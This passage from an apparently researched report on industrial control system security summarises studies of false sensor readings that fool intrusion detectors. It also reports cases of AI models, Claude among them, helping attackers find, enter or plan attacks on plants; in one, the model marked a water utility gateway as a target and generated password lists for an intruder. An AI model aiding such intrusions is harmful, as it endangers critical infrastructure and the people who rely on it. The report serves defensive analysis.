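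*Baiting AI* provides better evidence about real equipment, but for a different kind of attack. Its attack policies, trained by reinforcement learning, disturbed the timing of a liquid-mixing process run by a Siemens controller in a laboratory. An attacker who couldn't see inside the five neural network intrusion detectors reduced their recall by 17 to 28 percent. Partial knowledge of the detectors raised the reduction to between 29 and 69 percent, and full knowledge raised it to as much as 99.95 percent. Keeping the detectors' details secret therefore made the attacks much less effective in this test. The paper didn't test detectors based on physical relations, so it provides no evidence that these attacks would pass a mass-balance check.

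The next table sets these attacks beside earlier ones.

| What the attacker knew | Study and plant | What the attacker controlled | Checks in place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full: model and detector | Azzam and colleagues, simulated reactor | Level reading | Chi-squared | Overflow after 34 hours, no alarm |
| Full: model, test and threshold | Urbina and colleagues, real water testbed | Level reading | Single limit or CUSUM | Large spills with the single limit, none with CUSUM |
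| Full: grid layout and line properties | Liu, Ning and Reiter, simulated grid | Usually 10 of 1,122 meters | Residual test | Chosen part of the state falsified, residual unchanged |
| Partial: every formula, but no live internal values | Umsonst and Sandberg, real heaters | Temperature readings | Chi-squared | 18°C too hot, no alarm |
| Partial: no view inside the detectors | *Baiting AI*, real mixing process | Timing of messages | Five neural networks | Recall down 17 to 28 percent |
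| Historical data and the general form of the equations | Xiao and Weng, simulated grids | Groups of meters | Chi-squared | 95% of false readings passed |
| Historical and live data from the altered sites | Islam and colleagues, simulated grid | 9 of 87 metering sites | Chi-squared, ten learned detectors | 82% of hours passed, demand error of 16% |

Both attacks that relied on recordings took place in simulated power grids. Grids suit this approach because the same equations govern all of them and utilities keep long records. A chemical plant has reactions, valves and operating modes of its own, so an attacker would probably learn less from the same amount of data.

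### AI help in reaching controllers

All the attackers in the table start with access to the readings. Getting that access is a separate task, and there is now good evidence that AI helps with it.

In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers exposed to the internet. The agencies reported that the scripts pose as monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory, settings and control program. The targeted models include safety controllers, which is worrying for plants that rely on one as their last defence. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing for later disruption, and wrote that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools.

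In September 2026, the security company Forescout reported tests that indicate roughly how much human help AI still needed. Its researchers wanted to adapt a working exploit for one industrial controller to a similar controller. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, succeeded after a researcher repeatedly steered it away from dead ends. The final stage took 8.5 hours of model time, spread over several days, and cost $536. Once the exploit worked, Claude took at most 12 minutes to write two working programs to run on the controller. A later attempt to add remote control permanently disabled the device.

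Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. But the successful stage used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the Opus 5.5 that designed relations for PIA. Less help is probably required now.

An intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, shows how an AI model can help an attacker without industrial experience. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how Claude, while exploring the utility's office network for an intruder, identified a gateway to the industrial systems and marked it as a valuable target. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude then generated lists of likely passwords, but none worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder got any further. Dragos concluded that the models of that time made industrial systems easier for attackers to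 find but gave them no new industrial capabilities.

AI models can also plan such attacks. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to an objective. In 2,520 attempts at complete plans, three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time, while the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, succeeded 36 percent of the time. Frenos did not name the models. The tests covered only planning, so they don't show how many plans would work against a real plant.

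In all four cases, AI helped someone find or enter an industrial system, or plan to. None involved false readings that satisfy a plant's physics. The evidence that AI can help produce such readings comes from small neural networks trained on one plant's records, such as Islam and colleagues'. The two kinds of help can combine, because an attacker who copies a control program learns which sensors drive which valves, and at what levels. Some groups appear to collect such knowledge deliberately. SecurityBrief reports that Dragos saw one group scan "entire control loops" of US industrial devices between March and July 2025.

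Defenders can also use AI to find physical relations, as PIA did in about three minutes. They already have clean records and access to the plant, which an intruder has to obtain first.

### What still defeats attacks that work on paper

An attacker who knows how to break into a plant does not necessarily know how to damage it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) supports this with about 40 attacks on industrial organizations in the second quarter of 2026, only a handful of which reached the machinery. The malware ZionSiphon was meant to raise chlorine and pressure in Israeli water plants, but a logic error made it delete itself. Even without the error, its main function would only have added text to a settings file. By contrast, an intruder at an Israeli food producer kept the right refrigeration valves open, which flooded the compressors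 with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them.

The best-resourced attackers have long had access to the necessary expertise. The sabotage program fast16, whose main parts date from 2005, altered the results of engineering simulations, and one of its triggers was a density that uranium reaches only when compressed in a nuclear weapon. Because attackers can tamper with simulators, a defender who derives physical checks from one should test those checks against measurements from the plant.

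Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, disagrees about what is scarce. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), he calls the activity in the August advisory the first half of an operation to cause damage and says the second half takes little effort. Frenos sells security testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but he may well be right about crude damage. An attacker who can write to the controller that moves a valve doesn't need to deceive the policy. False readings are then useful mainly for hiding the damage from operators and detectors. Easier access could therefore lead to more attacks made directly on valves and pumps, which a check on the policy's readings may reveal but can't stop.

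An attacker who does want to deceive the policy still has the difficult task of coordinating false readings in real time. Every false reading has to fit the unaltered ones at each step, while the policy responds and real demand changes. In the tests by Islam and colleagues, the attacker could write to all the compromised sites at once, without delays. A real intruder might lose access to one meter partway through the attack, and the next readings from that meter would contradict the rest. Attacks can also fail because of imperfect models, as happened in the KTH heater experiment with integral action and in Xiao and Weng's tests with fewer recordings.

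Separate steps of an attack have been demonstrated on real equipment better than the whole attack has. Researchers have used false level readings to overflow a testbed tank, and have overheated two small heaters without triggering an alarm. Intruders have gone further in some respects. According to Help Net Security, the FBI traced manipulated data on operators' displays to a campaign that had reached US government, water and energy facilities since at least March 2026. Nobody has reported whether the manipulated data would have passed a physical check. Large coordinated forgeries that satisfy a power grid's equations have so far succeeded only in simulation, as have the attacks on the learned pendulum and lane-keeping policies.
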